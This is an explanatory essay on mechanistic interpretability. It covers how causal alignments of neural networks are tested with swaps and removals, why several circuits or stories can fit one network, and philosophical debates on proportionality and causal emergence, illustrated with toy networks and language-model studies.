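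They also moved activations to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of this plane, but moving activations along that diagonal did not change the answer, while moving them along the other diagonal changed it by ten. When they did the same for genuine number agreement in Pythia, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

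Finally, they removed both coordinates from Llama's activations. Its accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, give or take 0.13 points. The plane may therefore contribute a little, but Llama is almost as accurate without it.

Self-repair weakens this last piece of evidence, because later layers might have compensated for the loss. The claim of independence is also harder to defend than it was for gender and verbs, since a carry and a change of ten are linked in ordinary arithmetic. Sutter and colleagues do not formally define when two directions operate independently in a network. Their evidence shows that the successful swaps are a poor reason to believe in this carry variable, but it doesn't rule out that Llama has one.

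### Carrying the variable as well as controlling the output

An alignment describes how a network normally works only if the aligned part carries the variable in ordinary runs, can control the output, and does both through the same activity. The copying network fails the third requirement. We can always read x from the value along r because of h1, but changing that value controls the output because of h2.

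Removal can fail as a test in the same way as a swap. When x is 5, the hidden units are (5, 0, 5). Setting the value along r to 0 changes them to (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output becomes −5 + 5 = 0. This makes the network seem to need r, but the output changed only because removing r changed h2. If we remove the whole plane of h1 and h2, the units become (0, 0, 5) and the output stays at 5. Sutter and colleagues avoided this problem by removing both of the coordinates that their map had combined.

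Each of the available checks has a gap of this kind:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Swap only the part that later layers read | Effects that depend on unread activity | Parasite features whose discriminative direction has another use |
| Swap the whole component | A direction whose effect the rest of the component normally cancels | False alignments in the residual stream, where swapping everything also moves the answer |
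| Compare swapped activations with ordinary ones | Dormant directions and hidden pathways | Swaps that land where other inputs normally go |
| Remove the directions | Parts that ordinary answers don't need | Parts that have backups, or damage caused by the removal itself |
| Try to fit an absurd effect, such as a carry worth 7 | A map flexible enough to join unrelated directions | Whether the sensible variable exists anyway |
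| Plot where inputs lie and where outputs change | Inputs that vary in one direction while outputs depend on another | Structure that needs more than two or three dimensions |

Another approach is to trace which components write to a direction and which read it. Makelov and colleagues did this for the residual stream direction in GPT-2. Without using DAS, they calculated the direction that would most affect which of the two names the later heads select. Its cosine similarity to the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions and 1 for identical ones. They also confirmed that the earlier heads, which signal the name's position, write along the learned direction. This is much better evidence than the swaps alone, but they could get it only because Wang and colleagues had already identified the relevant heads.

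## Rival stories and new inputs

Even if an alignment passes every check so far, a different causal story about the same network may do equally well. Researchers call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. For neural networks, many explanations tend to meet the usual criteria.

### Counting the explanations that pass

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, which are logical rules whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. They then followed the two strategies that researchers use on larger models:

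- **Where, then what.** Find a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's parts that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out what each part computes.
- **What, then where.** Write down an algorithm, and then look for parts of the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm says they should.

Neither strategy led to a unique answer. Several circuits made no errors, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could align with one network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which reviews the experiment, reports that the number of valid explanations grew greatly with the size of the network.

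We can do a small count of this kind on the hand-built same/different network. It has eight hidden units, so there are 256 ways to choose which ones to keep and set the rest to 0. Four of the resulting networks answer all sixteen binary inputs correctly. All four keep h1 to h4, g1 and g2, and differ only in whether they also keep g3 and g4.

Choosing the smallest circuit that fits the sixteen inputs, the one that drops both g3 and g4, can give the wrong description of what the network does on a new input. Suppose an object can also be a 2, and take the input (2, 0, 1, 0), where both pairs differ. The full network computes 1 − 1.98 − 0.99, which is negative, so it outputs "yes". The smallest circuit leaves out the two subtractions, gets 1 and outputs "no". The same input rules out the circuit that drops only g3, and (1, 0, 2, 0) rules out the one that drops only g4, so only the full network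 remains.

Sometimes rival causal stories are equally simple, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A always gives the right output, and so does a circuit with only B. The two circuits are equally small, and any rule that treats A and B alike ranks them equally.

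Adding interventions on single units does settle it. In this table, a circuit sets any unit that it leaves out to 0, whatever anyone tries to do to that unit:

| Test | Network | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X is 1, set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X is 1, set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X is 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
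| X is 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every row. Stricter criteria can therefore help, depending on the kind. Preferring small explanations led to the wrong circuit in the first example and to no circuit in the second, while a wider set of tests identified the right one both times.

### Different neurons, same answer

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests every part of one small group of neurons. It starts from Goodfire's demonstration on the model Qwen3-32B. The model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but when the researchers removed 18 neurons it answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers made little difference.

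Yavuz tried a similar experiment on three smaller models, using two-step questions, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model answers only the first step. This made the model prefer the first-step answer ("Simba") in 28 of 32 cases, while swapping random neurons never did. Yavuz then repeated the swap with all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

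Changing the preferred answer seldom required the whole group of neurons. In the *Lion King* case, 4 neurons were enough in one model, 7 in another and 8 in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets with no neuron in common could change the answer. This alone does not show that the models contain two separate mechanisms for the same job.

A simpler explanation fits the numbers better. Yavuz measured the margin, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the first-step answer, and found that the neurons' effects on it roughly add up. Suppose the margin is 4 and each of the 12 neurons lowers it by 1. Then any 5 neurons will change the answer, which makes 792 different minimal groups, many pairs of which share no neuron. But there is only one mechanism, a sum with twelve terms. The rival stories appear because we asked which neurons are enough to change the answer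 instead of how much each one contributes to the margin.

This would also explain why separate subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this evidence is only suggestive. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a similar general result. A large network has so many possible circuits that some with little overlap must produce almost the same final scores. If the winning answer has a large enough margin, these circuits also produce the same answer.

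Researchers still disagree about whether such circuits are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs to one task and got structurally different circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but found that the circuits performed the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by different but defensible analytic choices, measured what they do, and found that they were not interchangeable. These results need not conflict, since the circuits came from different procedures, but together they mean that finding several circuits isn't enough to show whether they are real rivals.

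### Which changes of description are harmless

Some apparent rivals only describe the same parts in different coordinates. Two training runs might each use a group of four coordinates for the same concept but arrange the information differently within the group. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger work out when such differences matter.

They call each group of coordinates a block. A representation is block-identifiable if we can recover every block as a whole but can't pin down the coordinates inside it or the order of the blocks. Suppose we have a story that reads each of its variables from its own block. Zaghw and colleagues prove that two kinds of change always preserve such a story, provided that we update the alignment to match:

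- any invertible change of coordinates within a block
- any reshuffling of the coordinates, as long as we keep track of which block each one came from.

They also prove that every change outside this family breaks at least one story of this kind.

Their example of a harmful change has two blocks with one binary variable each, x1 and x2. We replace x1 with y1, which is 1 when x1 and x2 differ, and keep x2 as y2. No information is lost, but we now need both new variables to work out x1. "Set x1 to 0" becomes "copy y2 into y1", which does not set y1 to a fixed value. As with the contrived translation of the circuit M*, the two models still agree exactly under corresponding interventions, even though x1 no longer has its own variable.

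A story can still hold after a change that mixes blocks. In the same/different task with four binary items, suppose each pair is a block and we flip both x1 and x2 whenever x3 is 1. This mixes the second pair into the first, but two items that matched before the flip still match after it, so a story about matching pairs still holds. A story that distinguished (0, 0) from (1, 1) would fail, because the flip turns one into the other.

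Zaghw and colleagues also tried moving interventions from one network to another. They used autoencoders, which compress an input into a few numbers and then rebuild it. The data came from four known quantities arranged in two pairs, and each network had one block per pair. They trained a reference network and ten others, and kept the four of the ten that rebuilt their inputs accurately enough. They edited a concept in the reference network and translated the edit into the other four. The results had errors of at most 0.012, where 0 is perfect, compared with about 0.008 when the same four networks rebuilt unedited inputs.

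This was an easy case, because the networks' structure matched the way the data had been made and the researchers had labels for the concepts. The theorem is also limited, because it assumes a correct story and the right blocks, and only establishes which redescriptions are safe. It reduces the number of rivals we need to consider, but we can't use it to decide whether to group the first item with the second or with the third.

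### The wrong cause on the right inputs

Testing too few inputs can also let a false story pass. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a network with two inputs, X1 and X2. A middle unit, X3, copies X1, and the output, X5, copies X3. X2 does not affect the output.

Suppose we only look at the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The story has three variables, Y1, Y2 and Y3, where Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. We correctly align Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5, but wrongly align Y1 with X2.

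1. With no intervention, X2 always has the same value as X1, so the story correctly predicts the middle unit and the output.
2. If we set X3 to 1 on the input (0, 0), the output becomes 1. In the story, setting Y2 to 1 makes Y3 equal 1 while Y1 stays at 0. All three values match.
3. The other settings of X3 work in the same way, so the story passes.
4. On the new input (1, 0), the story reads Y1 as 0 and predicts an output of 0. The network's output is 1.

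The post rejects the reply that the story is correct for the inputs we chose and was never claimed to hold for others. People study a network's mechanism partly to predict what it will do next, and anyone using this story to do so would watch the wrong input.

A commenter points out that no finite set of inputs can rule out a failure on a new one. For any story that fits the inputs tested so far, we can imagine another network that behaves identically on all of them and differently on the next. The author agrees, but objects to the story because it gets the mechanism wrong even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), where all its predictions are right. Another commenter suggests restricting the story to inputs where X1 equals X2. That would prevent the false prediction, but the author doesn't think it would make the story a good explanation.

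The best reply is that the test never checked the claim about X2. It set the middle unit, but it never changed X2 while leaving X1 alone, because that would have produced an input outside the permitted two. On the interventionist view, that is the change that shows whether X2 is a cause. The test does support the claim that X3 controls the output, which is true.

The input (1, 0) is possible, and it was missing only because the examiner chose to leave it out. This differs from the same/different network, where it was fair to exclude the setting (1, 1) for h1 and h2 because no input could produce it. Anyone who can read the weights can also see directly that X3 takes its value from X1.

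This reply preserves the definition, but in practice a researcher has to know about a condition such as "X1 equals X2" before stating it, and two properties may go together in a real set of test prompts without anyone noticing. For example, every price above the lower limit might happen to have two digits before the decimal point. Swaps then couldn't distinguish "above the limit" from "has two digits", and an IIA of 100% wouldn't reveal the problem. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes the related point that definitions of exact abstraction assume a fixed environment without saying how the abstraction depends on it.

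### Predicting inputs nobody used

In their essay on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues lean towards saying that, if control is all we want, even a contrived translation is enough for a network to implement an algorithm. But they think a good explanation of an intelligent system should also help to predict what the system will do on inputs that weren't used to find the explanation. Their reasons are that we see only a small sample of what the system does, and that a task such as "judge whether two things are the same" has no complete list of instances.

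They imagine a child who solves the same/different task with pictures of shapes and faces. We suppose the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. If so, a child who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow should also succeed with arrows. If the child fails, we should conclude that the variable we called "same" meant something narrower, such as "same facial expression". The story holds for new items only if the child can apply the old procedure to them.

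Two rival stories matched the hand-built network on all sixteen binary inputs. One was "count the 1s and check for an even total", and the other was "compare item 1 with item 3, and item 2 with item 4". Both fail on (2, 0, 1, 0), the input that also ruled out the smallest circuit. The network outputs "yes", but the first story predicts "no" because there is only one 1, and the second predicts "no" because items 1 and 3 differ while items 2 and 4 match.

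Language models rarely allow such a clean test, because their accuracy on unfamiliar inputs falls without dropping to zero. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, therefore asked only whether knowing the variables a model uses on familiar prompts lets us tell which of its answers to unfamiliar prompts are correct. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct on five tasks and changed the prompts for each task in two ways.

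Their most successful method is called counterfactual simulation. On the task of judging whether a price lies between two limits, it works like this:

1. Use DAS on ordinary prompts to find the directions that carry the story's variables.
2. Give the model a new kind of prompt, with the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars, for example, and record its activations along those directions.
3. Swap the recorded activations into several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
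4. Count how often the model then gives the answer that the story predicts.

If most of the swaps work, the model has probably turned the lira price into the same internal variable it uses for dollars, and its answer is probably right. If they fail, the model has probably handled the lira price some other way.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two common alternatives. One is the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gives to its own answer. The other is a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, using activations at the last position of the prompt. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for six of the ten changes:

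| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence (best of four versions) | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency format | 96% to 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Finding the other name, new language | 98% to 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, new language | 90% to 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Recalling facts, new worked examples | 90% to 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
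| Multiple choice, distracting text | 65% to 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following instructions, new wording | 97% to 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, with a reported average improvement of about 14% over earlier methods. On familiar price questions, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91. With the new currency format, the probe fell to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.86. Many features of the activations predicted correct answers on familiar prompts, but the few that still did so on new prompts were mostly those the model used to produce its answers.

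The method did worse when the causal story had little detail. On familiar multiple-choice questions about many subjects, the only story available was the questions' shared format, and plain confidence scored slightly higher, 0.81 to 0.79. Another method, which takes less compute, checks how clearly the activations correspond to one value of the variable. It was unreliable, scoring only 0.60 on familiar factual questions.

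Huang and colleagues also compared these scores with IIA. Alignments with a higher IIA were generally better at predicting correct answers, but the improvement stopped once IIA was close to 100%. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly on new prompts, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to get the answer right. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two alignments have similar IIA, we should prefer the one that predicts better.

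This is an encouraging but incomplete test of the proposal by Geiger and colleagues. The method evaluates an answer the model has already given rather than using the story to forecast it. When the swaps fail, we learn that the story has stopped applying, but not what the model is doing instead. Huang and colleagues also used stories that earlier work had supported. They didn't check whether a false story with an equally high IIA would have predicted any worse, which we would need to know to choose between rivals.

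Success on new inputs can also mislead. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small Qwen model answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to 0 reduced its margin for the right answer by 27%, and by 24% on ten questions not used to choose them. But giving the neurons the values they had on other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model depends on these neurons, but there is no sign that they carry information about particular capitals. A test on new inputs therefore has to use a prediction that depends on the variable's value, as in counterfactual simulation, and not just on whether the neurons are working.

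### One story, several, or a weak test

People draw different conclusions from this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so there is a definite answer to how well an explanation fits a model. On this view, a tie between two stories usually means that the testing isn't finished. The network with units A and B supports this view, because four more interventions ruled out all but one circuit. In language models, the best evidence for it would be that new interventions and inputs keep ruling out rival stories, and that teams using different methods reach the same story.

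Others think having several stories is normal. Sun and Toneva point out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, so changing the level gives another valid interpretation of the same circuit. The whole circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. This view gains support when the surviving stories never contradict each other, either because one summarizes the other or because they agree on every further test. The interchangeable circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* would be an example.

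The remaining view is that non-uniqueness exposes a fault in the criterion. The LessWrong puzzle takes this view of causal abstraction in general. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues similarly call matching an algorithm under intervention necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account. The evidence is a pair of stories that both pass the accepted test but disagree about something the network does, such as its output when X1 is 1 and X2 is 0.

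We can't decide between these views by counting the explanations that pass, because a count like the one by Méloux and colleagues includes harmless redescriptions as well as real contradictions. Two stories are rivals, and at most one is right, if some further intervention or input would distinguish them. Otherwise, the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

One useful experiment, which nobody seems to have run, would compare two alignments for the price task that have the same IIA on dollar prices, one from a rotation and one from a highly flexible map. We would use each to predict which lira questions the model gets right. If the flexible map did just as well, prediction on new inputs would be no better than IIA at exposing contrived alignments. Such a map failed on new names in an untrained model, which suggests that it would do worse here too, but that model couldn't do the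 task in the first place.

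## Choosing the level of description

Two causal stories can both describe a network correctly but differ in detail. In the same/different story, B1 records only whether the first pair matches. A finer story could give each pair a variable with three values ("equal", "first item larger" and "second item larger") and output "yes" when both pairs are equal or both are unequal. On the hand-built network with binary inputs, (h1, h2) is (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in these three cases, so the finer story has an obvious alignment and correctly predicts every swap. The coarser story also predicts every swap correctly, so we can't use swaps to choose between them.

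One of them may still be the better causal explanation. Philosophers discuss this in terms of proportionality, the idea that a description of a cause should contain just enough detail to account for the effect.

### The pigeon and the scarlet target

The standard example comes from a 1992 paper by Stephen Yablo. A pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red targets and nothing else, sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo preferred to say that she pecked because the target was red. "Scarlet" is too specific, because Sophie would also have pecked at crimson, and "coloured" is too general, because she wouldn't have pecked at blue.

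Yablo's exact version has two tests. A cause C is proportional to an effect E if both of these hold:

- If a more general property had been present without C, E would not have happened.
- If C had been present without some more specific version of it, E would still have happened.

"Red" passes both tests. "Scarlet" fails the first, because a red target that wasn't scarlet would still have made Sophie peck. "Coloured" fails the second.

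The hand-built network gives "no" on the input (1, 0, 1, 1), where h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. Swapping the two values changes nothing downstream, because the later layers use only their sum. The description "the activations were (1, 0)" therefore fails the first test, as "scarlet" did, while "the pair differs" passes both tests.

It isn't clear how strongly Yablo meant this. In a 2018 paper, Woodward reports that Yablo did not require proportionality for a causal claim to be true. But in his post *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward says Yablo called the claim about scarlet false in this case. Much of the later debate is about which of these views is right.

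### What a causal claim leaves out

In *Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward, 2018), proportionality ranks causal claims that are already true. Woodward starts from the minimal condition that X causes Y if at least one intervention that changes X would change Y. "Scarlet or not scarlet" meets this condition because changing the target from scarlet to blue stops the pecking.

A causal claim can assert a dependence that doesn't exist, which Woodward calls falsity, or leave out one that does, which is omission. The claim about scarlet omits that Sophie also pecks at other shades of red. Woodward's rule is to prefer, among true claims about the same effect, those that represent more fully what the effect depends on, other things being equal.

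Descriptions can omit relevant information to different degrees. Ross connects proportionality with the percentage of variation in an effect that a cause explains. Suppose the second pair in the network matches and the four possible first pairs are equally likely. Whether the activations are exactly (1, 0) then explains a third of the variation in the answer, while whether the first pair differs explains all of it.

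The ranking also depends on which effect we want to explain. Suppose the items can be any whole number from 0 to 9, and the second pair still matches. The network's output is then 0.01 times the difference between the first two items, so it ranges from 0 to 0.09. B1 is enough to explain whether the answer is "yes" or "no", but not why the output was 0.03 on one input and 0.07 on another.

The finer story, with its three values for each pair, is similar to a case Woodward considers, in which a colour variable has a separate value for every shade and a rule lists which shades make Sophie peck. This description omits nothing, so it satisfies the requirement as well as "red" does, although it is less economical. Proportionality in this form therefore permits the coarser variable but does not require it.

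### When the details stop mattering

Woodward explains why the coarser variable is permissible with a notion called conditional irrelevance. Let X be a high-level variable, Y the low-level details and E the effect. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if:

1. some intervention on X changes E
2. some intervention on Y changes E
3. once an intervention has fixed X, no further change in Y that is consistent with that value of X changes E.

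In the network, X is B1, Y is the pair of activations and E is the answer. Changing either B1 or the activations can change the answer. But the activations affect the answer only through B1, so once B1 is fixed at "different", the answer is the same whether they are (1, 0) or (0, 1).

This is close to the requirement that all realizers of a high-level value have the same effects, but it also requires X itself to matter. The idle variable D1 trivially met the earlier requirement but fails the first condition here.

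Conditional irrelevance is also more demanding than multiple realizability. Total cholesterol has several realizers, but it fails the third condition.

Woodward gives the example of a gas. Given its temperature and a few other large-scale quantities, the positions and speeds of its molecules make almost no further difference to its large-scale behaviour, so a handful of variables can replace an enormous number. Woodward accepts that complete irrelevance may be uncommon. *Autonomy generalised* extends the definition to partial cases, where the high-level facts make only some of the details irrelevant. Such cases are probably the norm in language models, where even the best stories mispredict the results of some swaps.

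### When a general cause excludes a specific one

Woodward thinks the exact activations are still a cause of the answer "no", even if naming them isn't the best way to explain it. List and Menzies (2009) go further in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, arguing that a high-level cause can prevent its own realizer from counting as a cause. This reverses the usual exclusion argument, in which the physical cause prevents the mental one from counting as a cause.

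One approach starts from the idea that causes make a difference to their effects. F makes a difference to G if G is present in every relevantly similar situation that has F, and absent in every relevantly similar situation that lacks F. Suppose a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 mg or more, but not at lower doses, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. Taking exactly 150 mg did not, because 200 mg would also have worked, and taking more than 50 mg did not, because 100 mg would have failed.

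Their main example is an experiment by Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded neurons in monkeys and predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many patterns of firing can realize the same intention to reach for a target. With a different one of these patterns, the monkey would still have reached for the same target. By List and Menzies's standard, the intention caused the movement, rather than the particular pattern of firing.

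List and Menzies prove exactly when a high-level cause excludes its low-level realizer as a cause. Let M be a high-level property that makes a difference to an effect, and let N be the low-level state that realizes M on this occasion. Of the situations without N, consider those most similar to the actual one. M excludes N as a cause if and only if, in at least one of these situations, M is still present and the effect still occurs. List and Menzies then call the link between M and the effect "realization-insensitive". If the effect would disappear whenever M had a different realizer in these situations, M and N are both causes. A lower-level property can also exclude a higher-level one. For example, if a pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson, a target's being crimson would cause it to peck, but the target's being red would not.

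The proof doesn't specify which situations count as most similar, and whether one cause excludes the other depends on that choice. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), if the most similar situations include one where the first pair is (0, 1), the answer there is still "no", so "the pair differs" excludes "the activations were (1, 0)". If we instead measure similarity by how many digits of the input have to change, (0, 1) is two changes away, while (0, 0) and (1, 1), which both match, are only one change away. The answer then becomes "yes" in all of the nearest situations without the activations (1, 0), so the activations and B1 both make a difference and neither excludes the other.

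List and Menzies acknowledge that they assume a particular kind of similarity. They defend the assumption on the grounds that special sciences, such as psychology and economics, typically expect a high-level causal claim to remain true when the cause is realized differently. This describes scientific practice reasonably well, but the assumption makes exclusion depend partly on how we choose to compare situations. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) proposes a replacement closer to Yablo's version that still counts the properties of special sciences as proportional causes.

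Someone testing a causal abstraction doesn't need to rank situations by similarity, because the definition covers every allowed setting of the neurons. By this definition, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect, but that doesn't rule out calling (1, 0) a cause.

### Low-level causes are still causes

Shapiro and Sober object to proportionality in *Against proportionality* (2012). They take it to mean that "C caused E" should say no more about C than was necessary to bring about E. Suppose Y depends on X, and Y is 6 when X is either 3 or 22. If X was in fact 3, it seems absurd to deny that X being 3 caused Y to be 6 just because 22 would also have made Y 6.

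*Proportionality and Causal Dependence* gives the everyday example of a 32-pound picture that falls off a wall because its support can hold only 20 pounds. A strict proportionality requirement would make it false that the picture fell because it weighed 32 pounds, and true only that it fell because it weighed more than 20.

Shapiro and Sober base their argument on the idea that causal claims are contrastive, meaning that they compare what happened with some alternative. In the network, the activations being (1, 0) instead of (0, 0) caused the answer to be "no" instead of "yes", but their being (1, 0) instead of (0, 1) made no difference to the answer. The low-level claim is true once we state the contrast.

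Woodward agrees that X being 3 caused Y to be 6. Under an earlier version of Woodward's requirement, this claim could be true but was a worse explanation than one in which every change in the cause goes with a change in the effect. Woodward now requires only that we represent the dependence fully, and a formula that gives 6 for both 3 and 22 does that. This answers the objection, but it also removes the reason to think the coarser description is better. Like the formula for X, the finer story about the network has more values than it needs but is entirely correct.

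### The choice of variables

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that we can get almost any verdict from proportionality if we are free to choose the variables. Suppose a variable has only the values "scarlet" and "cyan". Sophie pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan, so each value of the cause goes with a different value of the effect. The variable therefore satisfies Woodward's earlier definition, even though it is even more specific than "scarlet or not scarlet".

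Franklin-Hall argues that requiring the variable to cover every possibility would rule out "scarlet or cyan" but make the explanation too abstract. Sophie might also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated her brain electrically. A variable that covers everything would have the values "red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" and "none of these". It accounts for every peck but hardly explains why Sophie pecked on this occasion. Franklin-Hall says that explanations this abstract suffer from "explanatory hypoxia".

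Woodward answers the first problem by comparing variables with one another. "Scarlet or cyan" omits what happens with every other colour, so "red or not red" is better. The answer to the second problem is that colour and tickling are distinct variables, because an experimenter can set each independently. A blindfold would stop the target's colour from having any effect but leave tickling as effective as before. The combined variable also omits information, because it can't represent this difference.

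The same argument applies to the network, where the equivalent of Franklin-Hall's combined variable is "the two pairs have the same relation", which covers every way of getting a "yes". A story with this as its only intermediate variable always predicts the answer, but it can't represent an intervention on the first pair alone. The story with B1 and B2 can, so Woodward's reply works here.

But if representing more dependencies makes a story better, the whole network should be better still, because it also represents what happens when someone changes a unit in the second layer. Franklin-Hall makes a related point by separating two ways explanations can differ in level. One explanation may divide the same cause more finely than another, as our three-valued variable does with B1, or it may describe a mechanism that the other treats as a black box. Franklin-Hall thinks that an interventionist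 can't justify preferring the black box, and that proportionality was only ever meant for the first kind of comparison. On this view, proportionality might help us choose the values of B1, but it can't help us decide whether to leave out the second layer.

Part of Woodward's defence is that an explanation has to show how the outcome depends on the factors it cites, not just that the dependence exists in principle. Saying that the stock market must follow from fundamental physics doesn't explain it. In the 1950s Richard Feynman said he didn't understand superconductivity, even though he had helped create the theory that governs the electrons involved.

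This defence is weaker for neural networks, because their equations are available and a computer can work out the effect of any intervention. Woodward even allows that someone can display a derivation that no human could follow. So a complete printout of a network's calculations might count as displaying the dependence, and we can't dismiss the low-level explanation on the grounds that nobody will ever produce it. Woodward's argument from conditional irrelevance avoids this problem, because it shows that we learn no less about the answer from the high-level explanation, even if the low-level one is available.

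Other repairs give a separate reason to prefer general explanations. Brad Weslake proposed in 2010 that an explanation is deeper when it applies to a wider range of possible systems. This favours the same/different story over the finer one, because every network that implements the finer story also implements the coarser one, but the reverse isn't true. For example, a network could replace h1 and h2 with a single unit holding the size of the difference between the first two items. It could still carry B1, but the unit wouldn't show which item was larger, so the finer alignment would be impossible. However, a story with no intermediate steps applies to even more networks, so generality can't be the only thing that matters.

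*Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) distinguishes two uses of proportionality. Some philosophers, including List and Menzies, use it to argue that high-level causes are autonomous. Others, including Weslake and Woodward, use it to argue that high-level causes provide explanations as good as or better than low-level ones. Shapiro and Sober's objection damages the first use much more than the second.

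### Measuring the difference in bits

In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, used a quantity called effective information to compare levels of description. To calculate it, we set a cause to each of its possible states with equal probability and measure, in bits, how much knowing the cause's state reduces our uncertainty about the effect. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a higher level has more effective information than the level below it, Hoel calls this causal emergence.

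To calculate it for the network, we fix the second pair at "same" and intervene on the first. Inputs can put h1 and h2 into three states, so each gets a probability of 1/3. The state (0, 0) gives "yes", and the other two give "no". Since the network is deterministic, the information equals the uncertainty about the answer before we know the state:

(1/3) × log₂(3) + (2/3) × log₂(3/2) = 0.918 bits

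At the higher level, B1 has two values, each with probability 1/2. One gives "yes" and the other gives "no", so the result is exactly 1 bit, which is 0.082 bits more than at the lower level.

The loss at the lower level comes from two states having the same effect. With items from 0 to 9, 18 activation states indicate a difference and only one indicates a match. Giving all 19 states equal probability yields about 0.30 bits, while B1 still gives 1 bit. So effective information does reflect a real property of the network, that many settings of the neurons have the same effect on the answer.

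Critics object that the gain comes from changing the distribution of interventions. Setting B1 to each of its values half the time is a different experiment from setting the activations to each of their three states a third of the time. If we keep the experiment the same, both levels score the same:

| Probability of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Information from the exact activations | Information from same/different |
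|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the lower-level score in the top row with the higher-level score in the bottom row. Under the same distribution, no coarser variable can score higher than the exact activations, even in a noisy system, because the activations determine whether the pair differs. Ordinary binary inputs, if equally likely, produce the distribution in the bottom row, so in normal use the higher-level description scores no higher than the activations.

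For the same network, the size of the gain also depends on what else we vary. If we intervene on both pairs, the gain almost disappears. The lower level then has nine equally likely combinations and scores 0.991 bits, while the four combinations of B1 and B2 score 1 bit.

Hoel replies that choosing a level is like choosing a code for sending messages down a channel. A good code uses more of the channel's capacity than sending every signal equally often. This describes the calculation fairly, but the lower level has that capacity too. Someone who controls the activations can set them to (0, 0) half the time and get the full 1 bit without mentioning B1.

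In 2022 Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee raised a more serious objection, that the averaging in Hoel's method can create ambiguous interventions. In the cholesterol example from Spirtes and Scheines, giving equal weight to the two ways of having a medium total would average risks of 10% and 80% into 45%, which isn't the risk for either. A good score on effective information therefore doesn't guarantee that setting a high-level variable has a definite result. We need to check conditional irrelevance separately, and once we have, the score adds little.

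### Correct or merely useful

Philosophers of interpretability have also asked what makes one explanation better than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect explanation with compression, because an explanation should be shorter than the data and still let us reproduce or predict it. But they don't think compression is enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. In a 2025 companion paper, they evaluate explanations by several virtues, including simplicity and how well they unify different facts. They say researchers still need a clear definition of simplicity.

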